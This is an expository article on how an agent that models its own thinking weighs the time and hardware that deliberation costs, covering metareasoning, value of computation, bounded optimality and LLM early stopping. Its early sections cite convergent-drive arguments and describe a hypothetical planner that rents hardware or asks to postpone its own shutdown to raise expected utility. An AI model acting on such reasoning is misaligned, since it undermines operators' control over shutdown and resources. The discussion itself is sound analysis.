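# Instrumental value of computing resources for an agent that models its own thinking

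## Thinking as an event that takes time and hardware

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A utility function assigns a number to each way events might turn out, higher for better, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is given the action. To find that action, the agent has to deliberate, which means generating possible actions, predicting what each would lead to and comparing the predictions. Compute is the usual name for the processors, memory and running time that deliberation uses.

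Theories of rational choice mostly treat deliberation as if it took no time or resources. A real computer takes time to reach an answer, and meanwhile it draws power and occupies hardware that somebody could switch off or put to other work. An agent that includes these facts in its model of the world may therefore have reason to stop before it has found the best plan, or to get a faster machine. It can have these reasons without valuing computers for their own sake. A thing has instrumental value when it serves as a means to a goal, so a fast processor can have instrumental value for a chess program whose utility function counts only games won.

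### A world that waits

The standard picture of an agent is a loop, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on agents that learn from reward, describes as follows. The environment presents its current state, and the agent selects an action according to its policy, the rule that links states to actions. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. None of these steps has a duration, so a policy that takes a week to select each action earns the same reward as one that takes a microsecond, as long as they select the same actions.

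*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) describes this arrangement as turn-based, because the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, as a chessboard does between moves. For tasks in which the world keeps moving, it reports, researchers have kept the loop by pausing a simulated environment during each selection or by making sure that selection takes negligible time. Research on automated planning long relied on a similar convention. According to *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024), standard temporal planning accounts for how long each action in a plan will take, but assumes that the planner has finished planning before the clock starts. The paper's counterexample is an autonomous car that has a truck backing towards it and should move out of the way immediately, then work out its route.

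An older and more exact treatment comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They consider a chess program that searches every line of play to its end. It would find the best move in each position and lose anyway, on time. To bring the clock into the theory they write the environment's state at instant t as X(t) and let the next state follow from the current one and the agent's action:

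X(t+1) = f(A(t), X(t))

A machine M runs the agent's program l one time step at a time. It takes the program, the agent's internal state I(t) and its current observation O(t), and produces a new internal state and an action:

(I(t+1), A(t)) = M(l, I(t), O(t))

The machine can carry out only a finite number of instructions in one step. Often the program has not reached a decision when the step ends, so the agent does nothing (a null action) while the world changes. The agent therefore has a reason to think briefly. But Russell and Subramanian define the machine, M, as a fixed interpreter outside the set of environment states, X, so no action the agent takes can speed the machine up, enlarge it or break it.

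### Outside the world and inside it

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call an agent a Cartesian dualist if it believes it interacts with its environment from the outside. The term refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The agent's actions respond to what it observes, but no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running his mind.

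Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this player Alexei. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows at once what each sequence of buttons will lead to, so he has nothing to gain from further calculation. He has no need to think about his own brain either, since his brain is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an agent in her position:

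- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment, and so cannot hold a complete model of it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

The four marks are interrelated, and the survey sorts the problems they raise into four groups. One group belongs to decision theory, where it is unclear what "choosing" means when the choice is one more fact about the world. The last two marks matter most for compute. If Emmy's brain consists of ordinary parts, then during an hour of thought those parts run and use resources while the rest of the world carries on. If she can also alter the parts, some of her actions will change how well she thinks from then on.

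The best-known formal agent of Alexei's kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computation. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AIXI's picture of the environment as having a slot that the agent fits into. A recent model of Emmy's kind has no such slot. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment whose own dynamics carry out the agent's computation, so each step of thought is also a step of the world. Any agent inside such an environment has less capacity than the environment.

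Every program that has ever run is physically in Emmy's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study without regard to any device, from the concrete computation that happens in computers and brains. All actual deliberation is concrete, but the model that an agent, or a theorist describing the agent, uses to predict the results of an action may leave out the hardware. For example, an agent may run in a server rack and choose its actions using a model that doesn't include the rack. A power cut would still stop this agent, but its own calculations would give it no reason to prevent one. A Cartesian model places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and observations. An embedded agent is part of its environment, and its thinking is a process there. The reasons discussed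 here arise for an embedded agent that also models itself as embedded.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers began to account for the effort of thinking when evaluating agents' decisions well before they asked what agents might do about the hardware they run on. As Russell and Subramanian recount, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1971 of a second type of rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", and in 1976 the economist Herbert Simon described the problem as finding the decision that is best after accounting for the computation needed to reach it. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed this idea into working methods for metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

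People worried about what powerful AI systems would do raised the other half of the question. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any goal gives a system "drives" towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a talk he gave in March 2008, he treated changes to a system's own software and hardware as unusually high-stakes because they affect everything the system does later. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the idea in terms of convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals, and he counted cognitive enhancement among them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, which people don't feel towards filing a tax return even though it is a fairly convergent goal today.

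The two bodies of work complement each other more than their separate histories suggest. Good's successors can calculate what another second of thought is worth, but models like Russell and Subramanian's hold the machine fixed. Omohundro and Bostrom let the agent rebuild or replace its machine, but they argue about nearly all goals at once and leave open how much a faster computer would be worth to a particular agent with a particular job. Under embedded agency, the same agent can both calculate the value of further thought and change the machine it thinks with.

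### A delivery planner and its computer

Consider a program that plans routes for a delivery firm, whose vans cannot leave the depot with their parcels until they have a route. The program finds a rough route almost at once, then improves it by swapping stops and keeping each swap that shortens the route. The early swaps save a lot of driving and the later ones save less. Meanwhile, the parcels lose value because flowers wilt and customers get tired of waiting. The program can stop at any time and send out the vans with the best route it has found. Its utility function counts only the value of the parcels when they arrive.

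Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, gave the name anytime algorithms to procedures of this kind, which a user can interrupt at any point and whose results vary in utility with how long they have run. *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) describes a close relative of the delivery planner, a robot courier in Manhattan that earns more the sooner it completes its deliveries. Boddy and Dean tested its planning methods in a simulated grid of obstacles. A robot that dealt with obstacles as it met them took about three times as long as it would have needed to travel the same distance unobstructed at full speed. A fully planned path was only about 7 per cent longer than that distance. Planning could therefore save most of the travel time, but it could also do harm if the courier stood still too long to do it. Boddy and Dean remark that planning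 a tour to avoid the Lincoln Tunnel at rush hour is probably worth the time, while a courier whose next stop lies straight down Fifth Avenue may gain little from refining its path.

Their courier decides how to divide its planning time but has no control over the computer that does the planning. Suppose the delivery planner does have some control over its computer. It runs on a machine in the depot office, and its model of the world includes that machine and the time planning takes. Besides sending out vans, it can rent a faster computer, rewrite its own search code, or ask the office manager to postpone a shutdown.

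"More compute" could mean any of four things to this planner, and they are worth different amounts.

Speed is the simplest case. A processor twice as fast finds the same route in half the time, so the parcels wait half as long. The planner could also take as long as before and test twice as many exchanges.

Extra processors speed up a job only to the extent that the work can be divided. Several processors can improve different starting routes at the same time, but an exchange that builds on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it. If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, extra processors cannot make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Coles and colleagues track wall-clock time and processor time separately for a related reason. In the model of planning they build on, deadlines are set in wall-clock time, but each line of search advances only with the processor time it receives.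 On a single processor, time spent on one line of search is unavailable to the others. A second processor reduces that competition but does not reduce the processor time that any one line needs.

Reilly and Lloyd (2025) explain in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, rests on a trade-off between computer time and memory space. A delivery planner with enough memory to store the driving time between every two addresses can look each one up. With less memory, it has to recalculate some of them whenever it needs them, which delays the parcels. Memory also limits which programs a machine can run. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits. That allows an enormous but finite set of programs, and the computer can play only as well as the best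 program in that set. Extra memory may therefore be very valuable when a machine has slightly too little to run a better program, and close to worthless once everything useful fits.

Running time is how long the machine goes on computing. Doubling it yields as many operations as doubling the speed, so the two are interchangeable for a program that computes digits of pi with no deadline. For the delivery planner, more speed shortens the wait for today's parcels, while a longer run on today's round lengthens it. Over weeks, though, running time has a value that speed cannot replace, because a planner that the office shuts down for good tonight will plan no round tomorrow, however fast its processor. Bostrom lists the two separately for a superintelligent agent, which could use extra computational resources to run faster or to run for longer.

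Such a planner has a reason to do something about its own computer if an available action would raise expected utility, whether or not a given program would discover or take that action. Sending the vans now, renting the faster machine and putting off the shutdown should all be judged by their effect on the value of the parcels on arrival. The value of computation for a further minute of planning is the gain from improving the route minus the value the parcels would lose in that minute.

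## When further thought is worth its cost

The theory of how to weigh further thought against its cost grew out of a theorem about learning that costs nothing.

### Good's theorem and its proviso

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. I. J. Good answered ten years later with a short proof that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses, and expects to gain if some possible result would change its choice. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

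Suppose the planner can send its vans by the ring road, which makes the delivery worth 60, or over a bridge, which makes it worth 90 if the bridge is open and 30 if it is closed. The planner thinks the bridge is open with probability 0.6. The bridge route is then worth 66 on average, so without further information the planner should take it. Now suppose a traffic bulletin in the planner's files shows whether the bridge is open. A planner that reads the bulletin can use the bridge when it is open and the ring road when it is not, which raises the average to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78.

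For the general case, write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results of the observation, and EU(a | Eₖ) for the expected utility of action a once the agent knows that the result is Eₖ. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(a | Eₖ)

On the right, the agent commits to one action whatever the result. On the left, it can do the same or choose a different action for each result, so the left side is never smaller.

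Good also counted looking through one's own records as an observation, and recommended it "provided that the cost is negligible". This condition matters for the planner, which would average 66 without reading the bulletin but only 63 if reading it takes so long that the parcels lose 15.

According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Bayesian lore holds that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves a hidden cost of learning. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the principle may be false even when looking is free. In their view, looking first is rational only when it is a way to make the action depend on the answer to a question. The bulletin passes this test because it makes the choice of route depend on whether the bridge is open, so the planner's only difficulty is cost.

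Computation also differs from observation in a way that Good's proof doesn't cover. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine someone who is asked whether a number is prime and wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. The question already contains all the evidence, but a person without a computer would sensibly pass on most large numbers. Standard decision theory has trouble representing this because its agents know every mathematical truth, so they learn nothing from a calculation. Halpern and Pass let the agent choose among algorithms while being unsure what each would output and how long it would run. The agent's utility then depends on both the payoff and some measure of complexity, such as running time or memory use.

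Their second example is a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change the probabilities of what the secret number is, so by the usual measure the information has no value. But it cuts the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, and people would pay for that.

It can be rational to ignore some evidence when processing each piece uses resources. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that reads a series of noisy signals and then guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question, losing a fixed amount of utility for each signal it reads. After a certain number of signals, the expected benefit of reading another is smaller than this loss, so the agent should disregard the rest. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can read the same sequence and stop at opposite conclusions.

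### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out in 1991 how to put a value on a single step of thought. In their definition, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give it in *Learning to select computations*, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs that computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. For an agent that looks only one computation ahead, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the definition as a formula. With b for the agent's present beliefs, j for the computation and b′ for the beliefs it leads to, the formula is

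VOC(j, b) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | b′) ] − maxₐ EU(a | b) − cost(j)

The first term is the expected value of the agent's best action after the computation, averaged over the computation's possible results. The second is the expected value of its best action now. For the bulletin they are 78 and 66, so the planner should read it if the delay reduces the value by less than 12.

A computation that cannot change the agent's choice has zero benefit, however much the agent learns from it. If a short detour made the bridge route worth 65 even with the bridge closed, that route would be better than the ring road whether or not the bridge was open. The planner would still learn more from the bulletin about when the parcels will arrive, but reading it would take time without improving the choice of route.

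At each point, the agent performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and takes the action that looks best.

### How long the planner should plan

The delivery planner improves its route in many small steps, so its progress is easier to treat as a smooth curve. Let plan quality run from 0, for the rough route that the planner finds almost at once, to 100, for the best possible route. Let s be the speed of the processor, with 1 for the machine in the depot office, and let c be the cost of delay, in the same units as quality, for each second the vans stand in the yard. The net value of sending out the vans after t seconds of planning is

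V(t) = 100(1 − exp(−st/10)) − ct

At speed 1, the planner closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the best route each second. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) analyses the same curve, with quality running from 0 to 1, as a model of computations whose partial results improve steadily. Its motivating example is a clinician who must choose a treatment while delay harms the patient.

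Plan quality rises at a rate of 10·exp(−t/10) per second, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, while the parcels lose c per second throughout. The planner should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens at

t* = 10 · ln(10/c)

With c = 2, the best time to stop is after 16.1 seconds. The route then has a quality of 80 and the parcels have lost 32.2 in value, leaving a net value of 47.8. Stopping after 10 seconds would give 43.2, and stopping after 30 would give 35.0. Planning for more than about 50 seconds is worse than sending the vans out with the rough route, even though the planned route is nearly perfect by then.

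With c = 12, the formula has no positive solution. The first second of planning improves the route by 9.5, which is less than c, and every later second improves it by even less, so the planner should act at once.

| Cost of delay, per second | Planning time in seconds | Plan quality | Loss from delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 90 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 80 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
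| 4 | 9.2 | 60 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 20 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Horvitz and Breese work through the cases that correspond here to costs of 4 and 8. Doubling the cost cuts the ideal thinking time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23 and reduces the value of thinking by nine-tenths. Thinking is worth most to this planner when the cost of delay is low. As that cost rises, the planner first thinks less and then not at all.

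### Thinking as a decision problem of its own

Most reasoners must also choose what to think about next, which the smooth curve leaves out. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat this choice as a separate decision problem, at what they call the metalevel. A state is the list of results from the computations so far. In each state the agent can perform another computation, which adds a result to the list and subtracts a fixed amount from its utility, or it can take an action, written ⊥, that ends deliberation. When it takes ⊥, it receives the expected utility of the real action that then looks best. The value of a policy for thinking is therefore the average utility of the action it ends with, minus that fixed amount times the average number of computations.

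Under this formulation, Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information would improve a decision by 5 units and each computation costs 1 unit, the agent should perform at most five computations on average.

The ceiling applies only on average. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain action as often as it likes. A simulated success and a simulated failure cancel out, so after fifty of each the agent believes what it did at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile, because the computation already used can't be recovered. With bad luck, even an agent that follows the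 best possible policy can use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

Finding the best policy usually requires looking many computations ahead, which takes a lot of computation. Russell and Wefald instead judged each computation as if it were the last, using the one-step formula above. This shortcut works for the delivery planner. With one-second steps and c = 2, the one-step rule stops after 16 seconds because the seventeenth would improve the route by only 1.9. Callaway and colleagues note that the rule is optimal whenever each computation adds less than the one before.

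The one-step rule fails when a computation is useful only in combination with others. Suppose a planner's current route is worth 60, and an alternative that crosses two bridges is worth 80 if both are open and nothing otherwise. Each bridge is open with probability one half, and each check subtracts 1 from the planner's payoff. If the planner finds the first bridge open, the alternative is worth 40 on average, which is still less than 60. A single check therefore cannot change the choice, so the one-step rule values it at −1 and the planner stops. But checking the first bridge, and then the second if the first is open, has a one in four chance of gaining 20. The checks subtract 1.5 on average, so this plan is worth 3.5. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues too long, because whenever it recommends another computation, so does the best policy.

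Such cases are not rare. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms begin with a set-up phase that doesn't improve the answer. Some also start improving again after stalling. For example, a route planner that can no longer improve a route by exchanging two stops may be able to improve it by exchanging three. In their example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by dividing the time between the first two cities. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all the time on the third.

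An agent can use a less short-sighted rule when each computation informs only one of the possible actions. Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy considers any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same action. They tested the policy on choices among 25 actions with unknown success rates. Its average loss over 1,000 trials, including the cost of the simulations, was well below those of the other policies they compared. The one-step policy stopped early, once no single simulation could change its choice.

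They also tried a stopping rule in the board game Go. Their program stopped searching when an upper bound on the value of another simulated game fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. Running a simulation on one move therefore meant giving up its possible use on a later one. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64 per cent of its games against the same engine using its standard search method. The advantage was largest for intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were very few simulations, and the saved simulations improved play little when there were very many.

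### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. If the planner spends a minute calculating whether to plan for another minute, the parcels lose a minute's worth of value before it does any more planning. The planner could first calculate whether that calculation is worth doing, but this takes time as well.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, calls the result an infinite regress, "an unbounded nested sequence of ever-costlier reasoning problems". The paper proves that deciding optimally when to think is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, but in practice the extra work is too large to ignore. The construction in the proof also runs the planning algorithm to its end to find out how much each step would help, and by then there is nothing left to decide. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the problem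 can be hard even without uncertainty. If the newspaper company knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city, finding the best division of hours is still NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. The problem becomes easy if returns diminish from the start in every city.

Horvitz and Breese respond by including metareasoning time in the equation. They divide total time into execution, metareasoning about how to solve the problem, and a constant for solving the equation that sets the division. In their numerical example, the constant is 0.01 seconds. For the delivery planner at c = 2, that would take 0.02 from a net value of 47.8. The regress ends there because the planner can get its stopping time from a formula and needs no further reasoning about whether to use it.

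Metareasoning can also decide whether to prepare before searching, for example by looking for a better way to search, so that the search itself runs faster. Suppose each second the delivery planner spends on preparation raises its rate of improvement, which starts at 0.1, by 0.05. At c = 2, the best division is 5.7 seconds of preparation and 7.7 of search, for a net value of 68.0, compared with 47.8 without preparation. If a second of preparation raised the rate by only 0.001, the first second would gain 0.3 and lose 2 to the delay, so the planner should begin searching immediately. However, the planner can calculate this only if it knows the curve in advance, not if it has to discover during the morning's work how quickly its routes improve.

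A rough estimate may be enough in that case. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) had an agent estimate the value of possible measurements only as precisely as seemed useful. This saved a significant amount of computation and barely reduced the quality of the final decisions. Lin's own algorithms also approximate, by assuming that the agent will think for at most one more step and predicting the benefit of that step from how much the previous one helped. In simulated grid worlds with strong winds, an agent using the better of the two algorithms reached its goal at lower cost than agents that planned for a fixed number of steps or at random moments. This held for every cost of thinking and acting tested in the basic grid. Looking several steps ahead made performance worse because the prediction errors built up. Looking only one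 step ahead is therefore a flaw in theory, but it can help an agent that is poor at predicting the results of its own thinking.

Russell and Subramanian respond to the regress by changing what gets optimised. Good's second type of rationality asks for the best sequence of computations for each decision, and finding that sequence may be harder than the decision. Bounded optimality asks instead for the best program. Write L for the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) for the expected utility that program l achieves on M in environment E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

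l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E)

The program's score already accounts for all the time it spends, including time spent thinking about thinking. A program that always stops after 16 seconds may therefore be bounded-optimal for the delivery planner without calculating the value of a computation. Some program in the set must be at least as good as all the others, so an agent can meet the standard of bounded optimality.

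Somebody still has to find that program. If an engineer does it before the planner starts work, the search doesn't delay the parcels. If the planner searches for a better version of its own code, the search does delay them, but every later round benefits. A rewrite that adds 600 units of delay and improves each round by 2 makes up for that delay after 300 rounds. A one-off improvement to an agent's way of thinking can therefore be worth far more deliberation than any single decision.

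Callaway and colleagues showed how a machine could make such an investment by learning. The true value of a computation is hard to calculate, but in general it lies between the value of one computation alone and the value of perfect information, which are both fairly easy to calculate. Their method estimates the true value as a weighted mixture of such quantities and learns the weights by trial and error. They first applied it to a task in which an agent may gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. The learned rule came within 5.2 per cent of the best possible performance at every penalty for gathering evidence, and beat the one-step rule by 20 per cent on average. On choices among two to five actions, it achieved 99.1 per cent of the optimum.

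Their last test counted metareasoning time against the agent's deadline. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and can run slow weather simulations for one city at a time. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a city that suffers heavy damage. The learned rule took between one and three milliseconds to choose each simulation. Callaway and colleagues deducted 3.6 seconds per choice to be safe, which meant losing at most one simulation over the whole day. The rule still led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, however long each simulation took. The test did not count the time spent learning the rule, which makes sense if the manager will use it for many storms.

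### Language models that learn when to stop

This theory gained a new use when developers found that large language models answer hard questions better if they first write out a chain of reasoning. The chain consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes time and computing power to produce.

In 2024, De Sabbata and colleagues applied Russell and Wefald's idea to training language models. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the chain's length. The model wrote four chains for each training question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for that question. They repeated this process five times. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

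For the larger of the two models, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 63.5 per cent with 146 tokens of reasoning. A standard method that rewards only correct answers reached 61.9 per cent with 215 tokens, and prompting the untrained model with worked examples reached 56.4 per cent with 254. On questions that the model could answer without any reasoning, the trained models' chains were up to half as long as on the others. The training taught the model to stop at about the right point, but not to calculate the value of a computation before each step. The researchers measured that value afterwards, using the correct answer.

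*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) trains a small classifier to read a model's internal activations after each chunk of reasoning and halt the model once the estimated probability that it should stop passes a threshold. The training labels come from the model's own answers, so the method needs no answer key. In *The Evolution of Thought* (2025), cutting the reasoning short at an intermediate stage led the model to write a longer answer, which offset some of the reduction in computation. The paper also finds that the best place to stop is not necessarily where the model first gives the correct answer.

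*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows how the best stopping point changes with the weight placed on compute, as it does for the delivery planner. At a weight of zero, the best policy is to reason until accuracy peaks. At 0.5, it is to stop at about 6,000 tokens, which halves the compute and loses about 6 per cent of accuracy. At 1, it is to stop at about 2,000 tokens. The paper also finds that models sometimes abandon correct answers after long reasoning. Good's theorem rules this out on average for an agent that draws the right conclusions from what it learns. Language models are not guaranteed to do that, so another thousand tokens can have negative value for them even when compute is given no weight.

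An agent can also stop thinking without giving an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abandon a problem partway through, when its estimated chance of success falls below the value of abstaining. Abstaining might mean handing the question to a human expert or a stronger model. The model has the same option to pass as in Halpern and Pass's prime number problem, but at every step of the calculation.

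*Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of stopping methods so far. Brown and colleagues paused recorded chains of reasoning at up to 40 points each and prompted the model for a short answer at each pause. In one chain, about an angle in a pie chart, the answer reached the correct 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106 and then returned to 107, where it stayed from token 1,573 onwards. They trained the model to end its reasoning only once its answer would no longer change. A wrong answer that no longer changed also counted as settled, because the remaining reasoning used tokens without correcting it.

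After training, the small model Qwen3-4B used 40 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with the average falling from 4,829 to 2,904. Its accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Capping the original model at 4,096 tokens used slightly more compute, an average of 3,115 tokens, and lowered accuracy to 87.7 per cent, because a cap cuts off the hard problems that need the longest reasoning. A separate controller that monitored an unmodified model used more tokens than the trained model and was less accurate. Much of the reduction was possible because, in 88 per cent of the original model's reasoning chains, a correct answer appeared early, typically about a fifth of the way through, and never changed again.

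Settle also handles the regress with little computation. The decision to stop is one more token the model can produce, so it adds no computation at run time, and a training run took about an hour on a single processor. But Settle fixes the balance between accuracy and length before training, and the model cannot adjust it when delay becomes more costly. A delivery planner that learned a similar habit when each second of delay cost 2 would still plan for 16.1 seconds on a day when each second cost 12. It would gain 80 in route quality and lose 193 in parcel value.

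## Thinking while the world moves on

A constant penalty per second of planning works when delay causes harm at a steady rate, as with flowers wilting in the yard. Most delays cause harm less evenly, and some make the finished plan wrong as well as late.

### Deadlines, decay and stale plans

Suppose the delivery planner must send out its vans within 10 seconds, before the depot gate closes, and the parcels lose no value in the meantime. The planner should then use all the time it has. In 10 seconds it reaches a plan quality of 63.2 at speed 1 and 86.5 at speed 2. An eleventh second at speed 1 would raise the quality to 66.7, but the vans could no longer leave. The planner also has to allow time for the steps that follow planning. If transmitting the route takes a second, planning at speed 1 must stop after nine seconds, with a quality of 59.3.

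Many deadlines come without an exact time. Lin gives the example of a Mars rover that plans while a sandstorm approaches, and of a space probe that needs time to plan a safe landing on a comet but loses its chance if the comet moves out of range. An agent in this position can treat the deadline as a risk that it runs every second. Suppose the gate may close at any moment, with a chance of about 2 per cent per second, and a plan is worthless once it has closed. The expected value of planning for t seconds at speed 1 is then

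V(t) = 100(1 − exp(−t/10)) · exp(−0.02t)

The expected value is highest at 17.9 seconds, when it reaches 58.2 and the plan has a quality of 83.3. The formula also applies if the gate stays open but the benefit of a good route shrinks by 2 per cent a second, perhaps because traffic is building up. In both cases, the expected value lost with each second of delay depends on how good the current plan is. The loss is close to zero at the start, when the planner has only its rough route, and about 1.2 per second by the time it should stop.

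Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, built a stock-trading simulation with this kind of decay. When a gap opens between buying and selling prices, the first trader to respond gets the best price, and the advantage falls linearly with response time.

Delay does a different sort of harm when the situation changes while the planner is thinking. Suppose the planner is redirecting a van that is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a junction 100 metres ahead. The planner notes the van's position, thinks for 16 seconds and concludes that the van should turn left at the junction. By then the van has gone 160 metres and passed it. No parcel has wilted and no gate has closed, but the van can't follow the plan because it was based on the van's position 16 seconds earlier.

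In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) observed a language model making this mistake in the game Snake. The snake kept moving while the model reasoned at length, so the finished plan was for the board as it had been several moves earlier. When the model carried out the plan, it steered the snake into a wall.

The planner can avoid the error by planning a route from the point 160 metres ahead, where the van will be when the plan is ready. To do so, it must forecast both the van's movement and its own planning time. The method works well on a clear road but badly in erratic traffic, because the planner can't predict the van's position there, however carefully it plans.

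### The action already under way

Ramstedt and Pal proposed a formal framework for such cases in 2019 and named it real-time reinforcement learning. In the turn-based loop, the policy π selects an action a in state s, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In the real-time version, the environment moves on while the policy computes. During each step it is still responding to a, which the policy chose earlier, and the policy is working on the next action, a′. The two advance together:

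P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

Neither factor on the right depends on the other's result. The new action arrives too late to affect the next state, and the policy computes it without access to that state.

The policy therefore needs the current action as an input, as well as the current state. A driver who knows only that the car is in the middle of the lane cannot tell which way to steer next. If the wheels are already turned left, the car will be further left by the time the driver's next steering movement takes effect. In Ramstedt and Pal's framework, the full state of the system is the pair (s, a), where s is the current state and a is the current action.

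Ramstedt and Pal prove that a real-time problem is equivalent to a turn-based one in which the environment stores each action and applies it one step later. Ordinary learning algorithms can therefore handle real-time problems, though not necessarily well. An algorithm that isn't designed to account for the stored action has to learn from experience that its actions take effect a step late. Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, did worse when Ramstedt and Pal moved it from turn-based to real-time versions of the same simulated tasks. An algorithm they designed for the real-time case outperformed it in both settings.

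In the framework, thinking takes time, but the agent always has exactly one time step to select an action. Finishing early doesn't help, because the action still waits for the next observation, and a policy that needs longer has to be split into stages that each fit into a step.

### More processors for a slow model

A large neural network may need many time steps to choose one action, and the environment keeps changing in the meantime. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) have the agent follow a default behaviour until the action is ready, such as standing still or repeating the last action. The choice of default can matter a great deal for a physical machine, but *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots, reports that researchers rarely specify whether a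 robot holds its pose, continues its last command or retreats to a safe state while its model reasons.

Riemer and colleagues measure what slowness costs as regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that acts at every time step. They prove that it splits into three independent parts:

regret = regret from learning + regret from inaction + regret from delay

Regret from learning comes from trying things out, and turn-based agents have it too. Regret from inaction builds up on the steps when the agent follows its default behaviour. Regret from delay arises because each action responds to an old observation.

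A Game Boy shows how much the last two can differ. The console runs at about 60 frames a second, so a network that takes half a second per action controls one frame in 30 and leaves the other 29 to the default action. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the regret from inaction never shrinks, however well the network has learned to play. If 30 copies of the network run on separate processors and start a sixtieth of a second apart, one finishes on every frame and this regret disappears. The starts must be staggered because copies that started together would also finish together and overwrite one another's actions.

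Every action still responds to a picture half a second old. If k steps pass while the network chooses an action, the worst-case regret from delay grows with

1 − pᵏ

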